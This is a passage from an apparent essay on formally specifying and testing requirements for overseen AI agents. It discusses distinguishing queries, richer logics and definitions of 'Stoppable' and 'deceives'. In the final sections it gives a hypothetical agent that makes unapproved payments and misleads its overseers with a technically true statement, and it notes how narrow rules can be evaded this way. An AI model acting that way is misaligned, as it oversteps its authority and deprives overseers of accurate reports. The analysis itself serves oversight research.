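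The engineer can also use Nitpick to check whether two drafts are equivalent. If it finds a chart that satisfies one draft but not the other, a manager can say whether that chart is acceptable without reading either formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies this idea to runs. In its example, the user accepts a run in which a pickup comes before a delivery and rejects one in which both happen at once. The program then generates a candidate rule that every pickup needs a later delivery. It shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, which satisfies the candidate. The user rejects this run, so the candidate is too weak.

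Testing a specification on concrete cases can reveal errors that a reader misses. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests model-written specifications for programming problems against sample inputs and outputs. According to Amster and colleagues, a language model that judged the specifications by reading them missed a quarter of the failures that this testing caught. Explanations may also help. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) asks models to explain which part of a formula matches which part of the requirement, and discusses a tool that draws LTL formulas as timelines. Relying on explanations alone would be unwise, though, given how little the English versions helped Siu and colleagues' participants.

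### Are richer logics easier to get right?

One argument for richer logics is that their formulas can stay closer to the original wording. "Everyone down the chain" becomes one set with two conditions. Storing a relation R instead keeps the formula first-order, but a reviewer also has to understand how the software updates R and why R contains every chain. Governatori similarly complained that people have to do the legal reasoning about the privacy act before they can write the LTL formulas. Higher-order logic also lets an engineer define a notion such as Closed once and use it by name.

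But richer logics also allow new mistakes. Drafts 1 and 3 misuse a quantifier over sets, which a first-order formula wouldn't contain. Experts make such mistakes too. Singh's axiom about maxims, as printed, prohibits every well-formed maxim, and Isabelle/HOL accepted it. Searching for a structure with one permitted, well-formed maxim would have exposed the problem.

The tests also become weaker. If two LTL formulas differ, a program can always find a run that satisfies one but not the other, but no algorithm can find a distinguishing example for every pair of differing HyperLTL or second-order formulas. An example for a HyperLTL formula is also a set of runs, which is harder for a manager to judge than a single run. The three confidentiality formulas discussed earlier give different results for systems with only two to four runs, and it takes some thought to see which result the company would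 want.

None of the experiments compares the same requirement in a richer and a simpler logic, so they don't show whether a richer logic helps. Two results suggest that notation isn't the main problem. Accuracy in Siu and colleagues' study didn't depend on the format, and translation gets harder as the smallest automaton for the formula grows, however one writes the formula. A richer logic can shorten a formula, but that may not make translation easier, because the behaviour the formula describes is just as complex.

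For the delegation requirement, the company can get most of the benefit of both approaches by stating it in second-order logic, testing that short formula on small charts, and then proving that the first-order version with the flag F implies it. The proof takes one step, because the flagged agents are the set X. The managers only have to agree on the second-order formula, since the proof fails if the engineer gets the encoding wrong. This works less well for requirements on sets of runs, where even small examples are hard to judge.

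### Words without an agreed definition

All of these tests take Stoppable for granted. In the company's model, an overseer can stop an agent if the permissions table lists the pair. If the table still lists an overseer who left in March, the correct formula may be true of the chart even though nobody can actually stop the agent. "Approve" has the same weakness. An overseer might approve 200 invoices in a minute without opening any, and the log would record 200 approvals.

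The company can at least agree on a better definition of these words, such as a permission held by somebody on duty. The word "deceives" in "The agent never deceives its overseers" is much harder to define. If deceiving means making a false statement, an agent that repeats a supplier's typing error to its overseers has deceived them. If it means making a statement that the agent believes to be false, an agent that has paid every approved invoice and also made unapproved payments can tell an overseer, "I have paid every invoice you approved", without its statement counting as deception.

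A more plausible definition is that the agent tries to make an overseer o believe something that the agent itself believes to be false:

∃q [ Believes(p, ¬q) ∧ Intends(p, Believes(o, q)) ]

Here q ranges over propositions, which are sets of possible worlds, so the quantifier over q is higher-order if worlds are the objects. The quantifier is useful because the definition has to cover everything the agent might deceive somebody about. But the formula also depends on Believes and Intends. There is no agreed test for whether a neural network believes or intends something, and adding more quantifiers wouldn't provide one.

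The company could forbid something narrower that engineers can check against its records, such as telling an overseer that a payment has an approval when the log contains none. That rule would catch some deception, though it would still allow the truthful but misleading statement about approved invoices.
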